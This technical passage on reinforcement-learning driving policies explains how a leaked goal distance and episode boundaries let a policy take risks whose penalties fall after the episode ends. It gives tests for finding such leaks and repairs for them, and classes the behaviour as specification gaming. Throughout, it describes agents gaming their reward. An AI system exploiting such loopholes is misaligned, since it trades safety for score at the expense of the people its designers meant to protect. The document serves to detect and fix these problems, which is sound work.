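In this test, the engineer takes observations from ordinary runs, changes one input and compares the policy's action probabilities before and after. The difference can be measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Suppose the policy brakes, holds its speed or accelerates with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when the goal distance is 500 metres, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 when the engineer changes it to 5 metres. The measure is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4, so the change has moved 40 per cent of the probability from braking to accelerating.

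The scene is identical and the network outputs the probabilities directly, so the comparison has none of the sampling noise of an infraction count. A trained network may respond slightly to almost any input, so the test needs a baseline, such as the response to changing the distance from 900 metres to 600. If there is a leak, the probabilities change little between those two distances but shift strongly towards riskier actions when the distance drops to a few seconds of driving.

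Sisask and colleagues ran a test of this kind on stop lines. In each of 63 scenarios, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road with a stop line. With the lines visible, the cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way, the opposite of what the line requires. Hiding the lines changed yielding in one scenario, in which the car on the side road gave way only when the line was hidden. Sisask and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence that the policy uses the stop lines.

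This result does not prove that the policy ignores them. If the scenarios are typical, one change in 63 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8.5 per cent. Yielding is also a coarse measure, because a car could brake slightly earlier at a stop line without changing which car goes first. Comparing action probabilities could have detected such a change.

In an older experiment, masking had a much larger effect. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), by Gleave and colleagues, studies a game between two simulated humanoid robots: a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. They trained a new blocker against a fixed runner. It learned to win without ever standing up, by positioning its body so that the runner fell over without being touched. To test whether the runner was reacting to what it observed, they replaced the blocker's position in its input with a fixed value,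 typical of the start of a game. Each of these results comes from 1,000 games:

| Games won by the blocker | Runner with normal input | Runner with masked input |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | 1% |

Without the input, the runner did worse against an ordinary blocker but won 99 per cent of games against the adversarial blocker. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, concludes that the adversarial blocker wins through the observations it causes and not by physical interference. Fixing a leaked goal distance at a mid-route value for the whole drive should produce a similar improvement, because a policy that uses the distance to time its risks should become safer near the goal.

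#### Inputs unlike anything in training

A masked input may be unlike anything in the policy's training data, so the policy's response may not show how it normally uses that input. *ReShap* (2026), which presents a method for explaining policies, warns that simple masking can create unrealistic states and unreliable explanations. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) describes this problem in a model that receives a flag for the experimental condition. Flipping the flag after training gave the network an unfamiliar input and made its simulated behaviour unreliable.

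*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that setting the speed input of a driving planner called VAD to zero increased its planning error by more than 800 per cent. The planner evidently uses its speed, as it should. But a speed of zero contradicts the other inputs of a moving car, so the figure does not measure how heavily the planner relies on speed in normal driving.

The objection is weaker when masking has no effect. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites an earlier finding that removing the perception input from such planners barely changed their benchmark results. If even an abnormal input doesn't change a score, the score probably doesn't depend on that input. Confusion also can't easily explain why the masked runner did so much better against the adversarial blocker.

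A better approach is to swap in values from real episodes. Naderi and colleagues did this to test whether the critic of their Crafter agent treats a full inventory as a sign that little reward is left. From each of 10,000 episodes, they took one observation a fifth of the way through and another four fifths of the way through. They then swapped the 12 inventory entries between the two observations and left everything else the same. In 8,906 episodes, the critic's prediction was lower with the late inventory than with the early one in both scenes. If unfamiliar combinations of scene and inventory lowered the prediction, the late scene would have had a higher prediction with the late inventory, which was its original one.

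To test for a leak, the engineer would pair moments near the goal with moments in mid-route, swap their goal distances, and compute the probability of a risky action for all four combinations of moment and distance. The policy has a leak if the short distance makes the risky action more likely at both moments.

Swapped values can still contradict the rest of the observation, for example when the distance is 10 metres but the image shows the route continuing for another 70. To avoid this, the engineer can swap distances only between moments with similar speed, traffic and visible route. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) implements both approaches, filling in hidden inputs either regardless of the visible ones or in a way that fits them. The stricter approach can miss a leak if all routes have the same length and the policy has a step counter, because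 two moments with the same count then have the same goal distance, and swapping them changes nothing. It's therefore worth running both versions.

#### When there is no obvious suspect

An engineer who doesn't know which input to suspect can calculate Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is revealed, taken over every order of revealing the inputs. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents FastSVERL, which trains a model to estimate the values instead.

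Shapley values can mislead when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose the policy in the twenty-step model receives both a goal distance and a step counter, but its network uses only the counter. At step 19 it takes the risk with probability 1, against an average of 0.15 over the route. *ReShap* fills in unknown inputs with values that fit the known ones, so either input alone is enough to predict that the policy takes the risk. Each input then gets half the credit, (1 − 0.15) / 2 = 0.425, even though the network ignores the goal distance. Shapley values are useful for listing inputs that might be leaking, but changing one input at a time better shows which ones the network uses.

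### Running the simulation past the goal

The engineer can also measure the harm directly by letting the simulator run past the goal, during evaluation only, with the route extended beyond it, and counting the penalties that occur in the following seconds. The extra time must be at least as long as the delay between a risk and its penalty. In scenes built from recorded traffic, the goal must also come early enough to leave some of the recording after it.

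The policy has never driven beyond a goal, where its goal distance is zero or negative, so a crash there may come from this unfamiliar input and not from a risk taken earlier. To distinguish these causes, the engineer can hand the car to a simple, cautious controller as it reaches the goal and at random points in the middle of other routes. Suppose 5 per cent of the handovers at the goal lead to a collision or an emergency stop, but only 1 per cent of those in mid-route do. If the roads and traffic are comparable, the policy is leaving the car in more dangerous situations at the goal.

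This test doesn't show which input is responsible. The policy could be using the goal distance, a step counter or the end of the drawn route. On very short routes, it could take the same risks even without information about the goal.

### Moving the goal

In this test, the engineer moves the goal, for example from 300 metres away to 600 metres on the same road, and keeps the start, road and traffic the same. The engineer compares how the policy drives just before the 300-metre mark in each case. If the risky driving moves with the goal, the policy is responding to the goal. If it stays where it was, the likely cause is the road or the traffic. The new goal shouldn't require a different turn or lane, because that would give the car a legitimate reason to drive differently.

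Moving the goal in the simulator changes every related input consistently, including the goal position, the drawn route and the number of waypoints left, which avoids the contradictions that masking can create. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly changed the simulated world by removing other vehicles at random. The policies did worse, although an emptier road should be easier, which suggests that they relied on the other vehicles in ways unrelated to safety.

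Robotics researchers use tests like this to check whether a robot follows its instructions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested a policy that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In one set of tasks, each target object always appears with its own arrangement of other objects, so the arrangement alone reveals the task. When given an instruction for a different task, the policy still completed the scene's usual task in 97 to 100 per cent of episodes and the requested one in at most 1 per cent. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) and *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) report similar behaviour in other models. These policies ignored the instruction because another input predicted the task just as well in training.

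Goal distance and elapsed time can be confused in the same way. If all training routes are about the same length, a policy that counts steps behaves just like one that uses the goal distance. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) distinguishes such cues by testing a policy on combinations that did not occur together in training. For the car, the engineer would start some runs a few seconds from the goal and make others much longer than usual. A policy that uses the goal distance will take risks almost immediately in the short runs. One that counts steps will take risks in the long runs at about the time a normal route would have ended, however far away the goal is. An engineer who only moved the goal might wrongly conclude that the second policy has no leak, because moving the goal would not change when it takes risks.

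### Retraining without the input

To test whether the input causes the behaviour, the engineer can train new policies without that input and repeat the near-goal plot. If the late risks disappear, the input was probably responsible. The two sets of runs should differ only in that input, whereas CaRL's comparison of drawn routes also changed the range and resolution of the image.

A policy's overall score is a poor guide to whether it has a leak. *DriveMLP* (2026) compares driving planners trained with and without information about the car's own motion. With it, the scores of two planners that learned by imitating recorded drives fell from 54.9 to 53.6 and from 61.3 to 54.8, while the score of a planner trained by reinforcement learning rose from 78.8 to 90.4. The information helped or hurt depending on the training method, and none of these scores shows whether a planner used it safely. A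 leaked goal distance may well raise the training score, as it does in the twenty-step model.

Training runs also vary by chance, so a comparison needs several runs of each kind. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained simulated agents to reach goals in mazes and varied the accuracy of the information the agents received about their distance to the goal. In one maze, with eight runs of each kind, the success rate was 2.2 points lower with exact distances than with learned estimates. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −11.3 to +6.9 points, so even eight runs could have missed a sizeable effect.

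With fewer runs, a large difference can be equally hard to interpret. In another maze, four runs with exact distances had an average success rate of 43 per cent, and two runs with slightly corrupted distances averaged 15 per cent. Sakib and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion from this because the first four runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 18 points. Similarly, a thousand segments driven by one trained policy give a precise rate of near-goal infractions for that policy, but they don't show how much the rate would vary if the engineer trained it again.

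If the late risks remain after retraining, the original policy may still have used the goal distance, because the new policies may have learned to infer the distance from another input.

### Probing the policy's features

A policy with memory may be able to infer the goal distance even without a step counter. In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated cooking tasks in which an oven runs for a fixed time that neither the observations nor the rewards give directly. Agents with enough memory learned to time the oven, while agents without memory had only limited success. Removing the step counter from a policy with memory may therefore not stop it from working out when an episode is about to end.

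To look for such an inference, the engineer records the policy's internal features during many episodes and fits a simple model, called a *probe*, to predict the goal distance from them. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) applies linear probes to the memory of a policy that flies a drone, to predict quantities that include the destination's position relative to the drone. It trains the probes on 250 simulation seeds and tests them on 250 others, so they can't succeed by memorising particular flights. Each quantity is scaled to have a variance of 1, and the score is one minus the mean squared error. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores about 0.

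A high probe score may be weak evidence of what the policy has learned. Sakib and colleagues found that a probe for distance scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether it was given a learned representation of the goal, the goal's raw coordinates, or a random transformation of those coordinates. In a fixed maze, the goal's coordinates determine its distance from everywhere else, so a flexible enough probe can compute the distance itself. The same would happen with a car that legitimately receives its own position and the goal's.

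*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses three controls that would also suit a leak test. It measures how well a probe separates two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Control | Finding a hidden path | Remembering an object seen earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled at random | 0.48–0.51 | about 0.50 |
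| Current observation only | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Memory network before any training | 0.55–0.60 | 0.94–1.00 |

In the second task, a probe could identify the object almost perfectly from an untrained network, because even random connections preserve traces of earlier inputs. A probe's accuracy on a trained policy's memory therefore means little unless it is clearly higher than the same probe's accuracy on an untrained network.

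Jeon and colleagues used raw inputs as their baseline when they probed driving policies for the future positions of nearby vehicles. The same baseline is useful when testing for leaks, but the results need careful interpretation if the policy has no memory. Such a policy computes its features from the current observation alone, so they can't contain information that the observation lacks. If the probe predicts the goal distance better from the features than from the raw inputs, the network has made the distance easier to read, perhaps because knowing the distance helps to choose actions.

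Even then, the policy may not use the distance. For example, a shared encoder may have learned it only for the value estimate. The engineer can check by changing the features. When Jeon and colleagues altered a network's internal prediction of where another vehicle would go, the car's own planned path, as decoded by a second probe, changed in response. To test for a leak, the engineer would shift the features in the direction the probe associates with a nearby goal and measure the probability of a risky action. If the probability rises, the policy's behaviour depends on the distance. The shifted features should stay within the range that occurs in real episodes, or the result is open to the same objection as a masked input.

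## Repairing a leak and the episode boundary behind it

The late risks in the twenty-step model occur only when the policy receives a leaked input and the episode boundary discards costs, so an engineer can hide the input or correct the boundary. Hiding the input is enough only if the routes are long and the policy can't infer from anything else that the goal is near. Correcting the boundary works even if the policy still receives the goal distance, but it requires a simulator that can run past the goal or a critic that can estimate what would have happened after it.

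### Hiding the goal distance

The simplest repair is to delete the goal distance from the policy's observation and leave it in the critic's. A car that has to navigate then needs other guidance. On test routes, the policy in *DriveZero* receives two points on the route ahead that move with the car. The far point is 12 seconds ahead at the car's current speed, or 60 metres ahead if that is farther, and the near point is half as far. At 10 metres per second, the points are 120 and 60 metres ahead, whether the goal is 200 metres or two kilometres away.

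Over the last 120 metres, however, the far point stays at the end of the route, so its distance from the car is the goal distance. To hide the goal completely, the designer would have to continue the route beyond it. *DriveZero* uses moving points only after training. During training, the policy receives one or two fixed goals taken from the recorded driver's later positions, so its input shows how close they are.

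Its tests still suggest that a policy doesn't need a distant goal point. Averaged over six nuPlan tests, the trained policy scored 93.0 with both points, 93.1 with only the near point and 91.5 with only the far point. When the developers trained a new policy for each of these setups, the scores were 91.9, 91.6 and 89.2, in the same order. Removing the far point therefore lowered the score by at most 0.3, which could easily be chance variation between training runs.

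Chang and colleagues use *goal dropout*, training one policy with the goal in its input some of the time and without it the rest of the time. If half of the training episodes in the twenty-step model include the goal distance, the best policy takes the late risks in those episodes and drives carefully in the others, for an average return of 0.3. Dropout thus leaves the exploit intact whenever the input is present. It repairs the leak only if the engineer then withholds the goal distance permanently, which the policy can handle because it has already trained without it. For the same reason, dropout makes tests that mask the input more reliable. The code should mark a missing distance with a separate flag, because a distance of zero also means arrival at the goal.

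Chang and colleagues also found that they could drop the reward for reaching the goal, which gave the policy an incentive to hurry. The cars keep moving without it because training also penalises the policy for departing from a model of human driving. Versions without the goal reward scored 0.74 for realism, up from 0.73, but their average distance from the recorded path rose from 4.1 to 4.7 metres. These comparisons vary the rewards, so they don't show how much goal dropout contributes.

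### When the policy can count steps

Hiding the goal distance from the policy doesn't repair the leak if the policy has a memory and every route has the same length. On a 20-step route, the policy can count steps, drive carefully for the first 17 and take the risk in the last three. Its return is +0.6, the same as if it had received the distance.

Varying the route length reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose route lengths range from 10 to 30 steps, all equally likely. A car still driving at step 27 could finish at step 27, 28, 29 or 30, and the penalty for a risk would arrive only if it finished at step 30. The car therefore has a 75 per cent chance of avoiding the penalty, just below the 80 per cent at which taking the risk starts to increase the expected return. From step 28 on, it is certain to avoid the penalty. Only three of the 21 possible lengths reach that step, so the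 policy takes an average of 0.29 risks per route instead of 3.

A policy needs a long enough memory to time an episode. The policy in *DriveZero* receives only the last 0.8 seconds of traffic, far too little to time a 22-second training run. One of the two models trained by Sisask and colleagues has a recurrent memory and could in principle keep count, so removing the waypoint count from its input would not be enough by itself to repair the leak.

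### Counting what happens after the goal

Suppose instead that the simulator runs for three more steps after the car reaches the goal, and that the training objective includes any penalties from those steps. A risk at step 20 gives a reward of 0.2 and incurs its penalty at step 23. Every risk on the route now has a net reward of −0.8, so the best policy drives carefully throughout, regardless of its inputs.

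The policy must not be able to make new gains during the extra steps. If the car can still earn 0.2 for a risk at steps 21, 22 and 23, the engineer has only delayed the exploit by three steps. One solution is to let a simple, cautious controller drive during the extra steps while the objective continues to penalize the policy for earlier risks. In real traffic, the extension may have to last several seconds to include every delayed harm.

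Another repair is to end episodes at random. The car continues past its goal, and at every step there is a 5 per cent chance that the episode ends. The average episode still lasts 20 steps. The penalty for a risk arrives if the episode survives three more steps, which has a probability of 0.95³ = 0.857, so the risk is worth

$$0.2 - 0.95^3 \approx -0.66$$

This is true at every step, so neither a step counter nor a memory helps the policy. In general, a risk that gains $b$ at once and costs $c$ after $k$ steps pays only if the chance $q$ of ending at each step satisfies

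$$q > 1 - \left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^{1/k}$$

The threshold is about 41 per cent for the twenty-step model, and it falls quickly as the delay grows. In a simulator with ten steps per second, a penalty that arrives after three seconds has a delay of 30 steps, and the threshold is only 5.2 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of ending would then barely deter the risk, so the designer would need a much smaller chance. Random endings also don't help if the episode still stops whenever the car reaches its goal.

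### Value targets where an episode stops

If the simulator can't run past the goal, the critic's estimate can stand in for the missing penalty. The value target at a truncation includes that estimate, while the target at a termination is only the last reward. Suppose the car takes a risk at step 20, the other vehicle is about to brake hard, and the code treats the goal as a truncation. An accurate critic values the state at −1, so the target is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. If the code records a termination instead, the target is 0.2 and the exploit returns.

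The opposite mistake makes crashes look less harmful than they are. Suppose the earlier car, which earns 1 per step and has six steps left, crashes and receives a penalty of 1. Its return should not include any reward after the crash.

| Last event | Correct target | Target after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at step 20, episode cut at the goal | 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Crash with six steps left | −1 | −1 + 5 = 4 |

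In the second row, the code adds the critic's estimate for a car with five steps left, as though the car could drive on. Ordinary driving has a target of 6, so the crash appears to lower the target by 2 instead of 7.

The error also reaches earlier actions. PPO usually combines one-step advantages over many steps, working backwards from the end of the data:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,(1-d_t)\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,(1-e_t)\,A_{t+1}$$

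Here $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly later results affect the advantages of earlier actions. The flag $d_t$ is 1 only at a termination, while $e_t$ is 1 at any end of an episode. Code that uses $e_t$ in both places treats every truncation as a termination. If it uses $d_t$ in both, it keeps the critic's estimate at a truncation but then adds the advantage from the next, unrelated episode in the buffer. With the discount of 0.99 and $\lambda$ of 0.95 used in *DriveZero*, about half of an error at the final step remains in the advantage 11 steps earlier.

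Bootstrapping is less reliable at the goal than at a time limit. A time limit cuts episodes at many points on the road, and the critic has data on what usually follows those points. If every episode stops at the goal, the critic has no data on what comes next, and a critic that receives the goal distance has to extrapolate to a distance of zero. Letting some training episodes continue past the goal would provide the missing data.

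### How five driving systems treat the end

Published systems handle the goal or the time limit in quite different ways, mostly for reasons unrelated to observation leakage.

| System | Treatment | Effect it removes | Incentive it may create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach (Zhang and colleagues) | New random target at the goal | Costs vanish at the goal | Collect reward without making progress |
| Tartu self-play (Sisask and colleagues) | Critic's estimate added at the time limit | Costs vanish at the time limit | Reach states that the critic overrates |
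| *DriveZero* | Run continues after arrival | Costs vanish at the goal | Stop once the goal bonus is collected |
| CaRL on nuPlan (Jaeger and colleagues) | Bonus for every step, including after the route | Nothing left to lose after the route | Avoid risk by barely moving |
| Gigapixel (Rowe and colleagues) | Restart on an empty road | No future reward beyond the goal | Hurry out of traffic |

In Roach, if the car takes a risk just before reaching one target, the penalty arrives while it is driving to the next. The episode ends only if the car crashes, runs a red light or stop sign, leaves its route or gets stuck. This almost completely removes the boundary at the goal, but because the car never finishes, it can collect unlimited reward along the way. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies trained with Roach's reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because standing at a red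 light earned the full reward for correct speed. A fully trained policy still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light. The speed reward is the main cause, but an endless drive does nothing to discourage waiting. To prevent policies from collecting reward indefinitely in this way, Jaeger and colleagues limited the total to 100 per route, so a car can run out of reward to earn.

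The Tartu episodes last 20, 30 or 40 seconds, so a policy with a memory could infer after 30 seconds that at most ten remain. With bootstrapping, this information gives the policy no advantage as long as the critic is accurate. But if the critic's estimate for some dangerous state is too high, the policy gains by being in that state when time runs out. An engineer can check for this by letting some runs continue past the time limit and comparing the rewards that follow with the critic's estimate.

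*DriveZero* gives the car a single bonus of 0.5 when it comes within 1.5 metres of its goal. The run then continues, and the car is still penalised for collisions and leaving the road. The car also receives up to 1/110 per step for driving quality, which limits the incentive to hurry. Arriving one step sooner raises the discounted bonus by at most 0.005, while a step of unacceptable driving loses 0.009, so a bad step is worthwhile only if it saves at least two steps. The six quality scores cover lane keeping, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. They don't cover progress, so a car that has collected its bonus may lose nothing by stopping in the road.

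CaRL's bonus gives a car that finishes early a reason to keep driving safely, but this incentive weakens towards the end of nuPlan's 15-second runs. Suppose the bonus is 0.05 per step and a crash ends the run with no separate penalty. A crash then forfeits 0.5 with ten steps left, but only 0.15 with three left, which is less than the 0.2 gained from a risk in the twenty-step model. Unless the training code treats the 15-second limit as a truncation, the bonus only moves the episode boundary from the goal to the time limit.

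A bonus for surviving also encourages caution along the whole route, and if it is too large, the car may hardly drive at all. Jaeger and colleagues describe this problem with another reward, which gave a stationary car full marks for comfort, speed and time to collision. That reward worked on nuPlan, where cars start at the recorded driver's speed, but made driving worse in CARLA.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator called Gigapixel and uses it to train a policy from simplified images, with a privileged teacher. When a car reaches its goal, it returns to its starting position in a parallel copy of the scene without other traffic. A car that crashes just before the goal therefore still loses its next drive. But if a car cuts in on another vehicle and then reaches its goal, it disappears from the original scene before that vehicle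 brakes. This repair would not remove the late risks in the twenty-step model. The empty road is also easier to drive than the original scene, which gives the car a reason to arrive quickly, although the simulator limits each car's speed to the recorded driver's maximum plus 1 to 5 metres per second.

Rowe and colleagues also hide the goal. Both teacher and student receive only a command to turn left, turn right or go straight, based on the recorded path 20 metres ahead, or "unknown" if the simulator can't determine one. An auditor should check whether the command changes to "unknown" when fewer than 20 metres remain, because that would reveal the goal. The training code also discards any four-second teacher trajectory that a restart or the end of the episode cuts short. This is meant to give the student complete trajectories, but it probably also removes many that the teacher begins just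 before the goal.

Some designers add a boundary to improve driving near the goal. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) end a car's episode as soon as its goal is behind it, partly to prevent sudden last-moment lane changes. The penalty for missing the goal grows with distance from it, so a car that misses by one lane loses very little. They also cut the goal reward by up to 90 per cent for arriving at the wrong speed, and by the same factor for a wrong heading. This partly replaces the missing penalty for arriving too fast, but it can't account for a following vehicle that has to brake.

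Continuing the run is the best of these treatments for a car that should drive normally past its goal, because the simulator then produces the actual consequences of risks taken late in the episode. Bootstrapping works well for time limits and for recorded scenes that run out of data. Restarting on an empty road is the weakest treatment, since it erases the consequences that the policy most needs to learn from. The systems differ in too many other ways for their driving scores to show which treatment is best.

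### An order of work

1. Correct the boundary in both training and evaluation. If evaluation episodes still end at the goal, the engineer can't tell whether the other repairs have worked.
2. Remove the goal distance from the policy's observation, along with step counters and other proxies, and leave it in the critic's. A correct boundary should make the input worthless to the policy, but the simulator may omit some harms or stop before they occur.
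3. Retrain the policy, preferably from scratch.
4. Repeat the tests that revealed the leak, on several newly trained policies.

The engineer can keep training the old policy, but this may be slow. For a choice between two actions, the usual update is proportional to the product of their probabilities. If the old policy takes the late risk 99 per cent of the time, that product is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for a policy that chooses each action half the time. The first corrections are therefore about 25 times smaller. If an unsafe policy must stay in use until its replacement is ready, the engineer can hold its goal-distance input at a typical mid-route value, provided tests first show that this makes the policy safer.

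The repaired policy may well score lower on the old measure. In the twenty-step model, the training return falls from +0.6 to 0 even though the driving improves. *DriveZero* reports a similar conflict. Adding a training objective for red lights reduced the violation rate from 3.9 to 2.0 per cent, but all six nuPlan scores fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. The nuPlan score does not include red-light violations, so the improvement could not offset what the change made worse.

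## Whether this is specification gaming, misgeneralisation or a data leak

In the twenty-step model, the policy that takes the late risks scores higher in training than its safe replacement. It is the best solution to the task as written, so the fault is in the task and the failure is specification gaming. A goal-distance input can also cause other kinds of failure, which need different repairs.

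### Four kinds of failure

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective but misses the intended outcome. In one of its examples, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead.

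In *goal misgeneralisation*, the objective is correct but the agent learns to pursue a different goal that worked equally well in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game whose only reward is for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that the feedback in such cases is accurate but fits more than one goal.

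The term *causal confusion* comes from imitation learning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses it for policies that copy an expert and fail because they mistake what caused the expert's actions. For example, if a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, a policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. That rule predicts the expert's braking very well but is useless on the road.

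*Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines *data leakage*, a fault in building predictive models, as introducing information about the prediction target that should not be available. An example would be a model that diagnoses pneumonia from records that include the antibiotics prescribed for it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers.

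| Failure | What is wrong | Score when the failure appears | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The task as written | High on the training objective | Correct the reward or the environment |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Too little variety in training | Low on the training objective | Train on more varied situations |
| Causal confusion | What the policy takes to be the cause of the expert's actions | Good match to recorded drives, poor driving | Let the policy act, or ask the expert about new situations |
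| Data leakage | The information given to the model | High until the information is missing | Remove the information and evaluate again |

### Why the late risks are specification gaming

No policy can get a return above +0.6 in the twenty-step model, so the training algorithm has worked correctly. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. Knox and colleagues also include the termination conditions, the discount factor and the length of a time step. A designer who ends the episode at the goal has therefore specified, probably without meaning to, that harm after the goal carries no penalty.

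The leaked input lets the policy take risks only at the steps where they increase its reward, so a flawed specification can be harmless until someone adds an input. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good training algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss. Extra information can also help a policy find such a loophole.

A short goal distance really does mean that the penalty will not count, so causal confusion is a poor description of this policy. The symptoms can still look alike, since in both failures an extra input improves the training measure but makes the driving worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which policies that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than policies without them, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation).

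The usual remedy for causal confusion would not work here. De Haan and colleagues train one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, run it with different subsets and favour those that give high returns. In the twenty-step model, the return is +0.6 when the policy receives the goal distance and 0 when it doesn't, so this method would keep the leaked input.

Data leakage is a closer match, since it also inflates a score with information that the designer should have withheld. But leaked features in supervised learning are often missing when the model is put to use. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) describes models that look accurate in cross-validation, which tests on held-out data, but can't be deployed for this reason. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) summarises the 2012 definition of leakage as covering information that would not legitimately be available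 at prediction time. The goal distance differs because a navigation system can supply it on the road, so the policy could keep taking late risks throughout its use. The recorded human routes in some Waymax tests are a more ordinary data leak, because no car on the road has them.

The critic is more like a supervised model than the policy is, since it learns to predict a number. It can use the goal distance without a leak, because it makes predictions only during training, when the distance is legitimately available. The actual time left in the episode does leak part of the outcome that the critic is meant to predict.

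### When the label changes

Suppose the simulator runs past the goal and counts every later penalty, but every training route ends in a car park. Slowing to walking pace at the end is then correct. The policy can learn to slow down when the car park comes into view or when the goal distance falls below 50 metres, and both rules score equally well in training. If a later goal is beside a fast road, a policy that relies on the distance will slow to walking pace in traffic. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the car is competently doing the wrong thing and the training objective would give that behaviour a low score.

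If the input disappears altogether and the software fills in the missing distance with zero, the car could behave as though it had already arrived and never set off. Shah and colleagues would not call this *goal* misgeneralisation, because they reserve that term for agents that keep their abilities. When they turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck, and they classed that as a loss of capability.

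An episode boundary can also cause misgeneralisation without hiding any penalties. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world, where they gained 1 point for each apple they collected and lost 1 point each time they collided with a monster. Shields earned no points, but they destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

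An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200, because it had experienced life without monsters.

Adding a little variety to training can repair misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Varying where routes end would help the car in the same way if some ended on fast roads. Neither this nor longer episodes would remove the late risks, because those increase the car's reward wherever the episode ends.

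If a critic relies on the goal distance, that is only weak evidence that the policy does too. Langosco and colleagues changed CoinRun so that agents could walk through the wall at the end of a level. The critic gave its highest values to positions touching the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin.

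### A test that separates the cases

The most useful test is whether the behaviour still raises the score once later penalties are counted. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a drive that contains the bad behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the version with the bad behaviour has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

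For a boundary problem, the engineer makes this comparison twice, first under the training objective as written and then with the later losses included. In the twenty-step model, taking the late risks gains 0.6 under the first objective and loses 2.4 under the second.

| Effect on the training score | Effect once later costs count | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it | Lowers it | Specification gaming through the episode boundary |
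| Raises it | Raises it | Another flaw in the reward, or acceptable behaviour |
| Lowers it | Lowers it | Misgeneralisation if it appears only in new conditions; otherwise probably incomplete training |

Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction between a wrongly specified reward, on which the bad behaviour scores highly, and goal misgeneralisation, where it scores poorly. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built the test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* on a related idea. They gave each environment a performance score that the agent never receives, and used it to sort safety problems into failures of specification and failures of robustness. For the car, the return with later costs included can serve as that hidden score.

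The test can mislead if the penalties it counts are too low. If the late penalty in the twenty-step model were 0.1 instead of 1, each risk would still gain 0.1 after the engineer corrected the boundary. Knox and colleagues found that low penalties are common. They calculated returns under nine published reward functions for driving, and in seven a car that crashed halfway to its destination scored higher than one that stayed parked. Under all nine, driving scored better than staying parked even for a car that crashed as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. Dangerous driving could pass the test under a reward function like these.

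An outside auditor may not be able to make the comparison. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

### Exploits that need no leaked input

Many policies game their specification using only inputs they are meant to have. For example, a car trained with Roach's reward waits at green lights because it is rewarded for standing at red ones. Jaeger and colleagues explain that lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waits through the green soon gets easy reward again.

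The policy needs to see traffic lights, so hiding them doesn't solve the problem. Counting later penalties doesn't help either, because a longer run only encounters more red lights.

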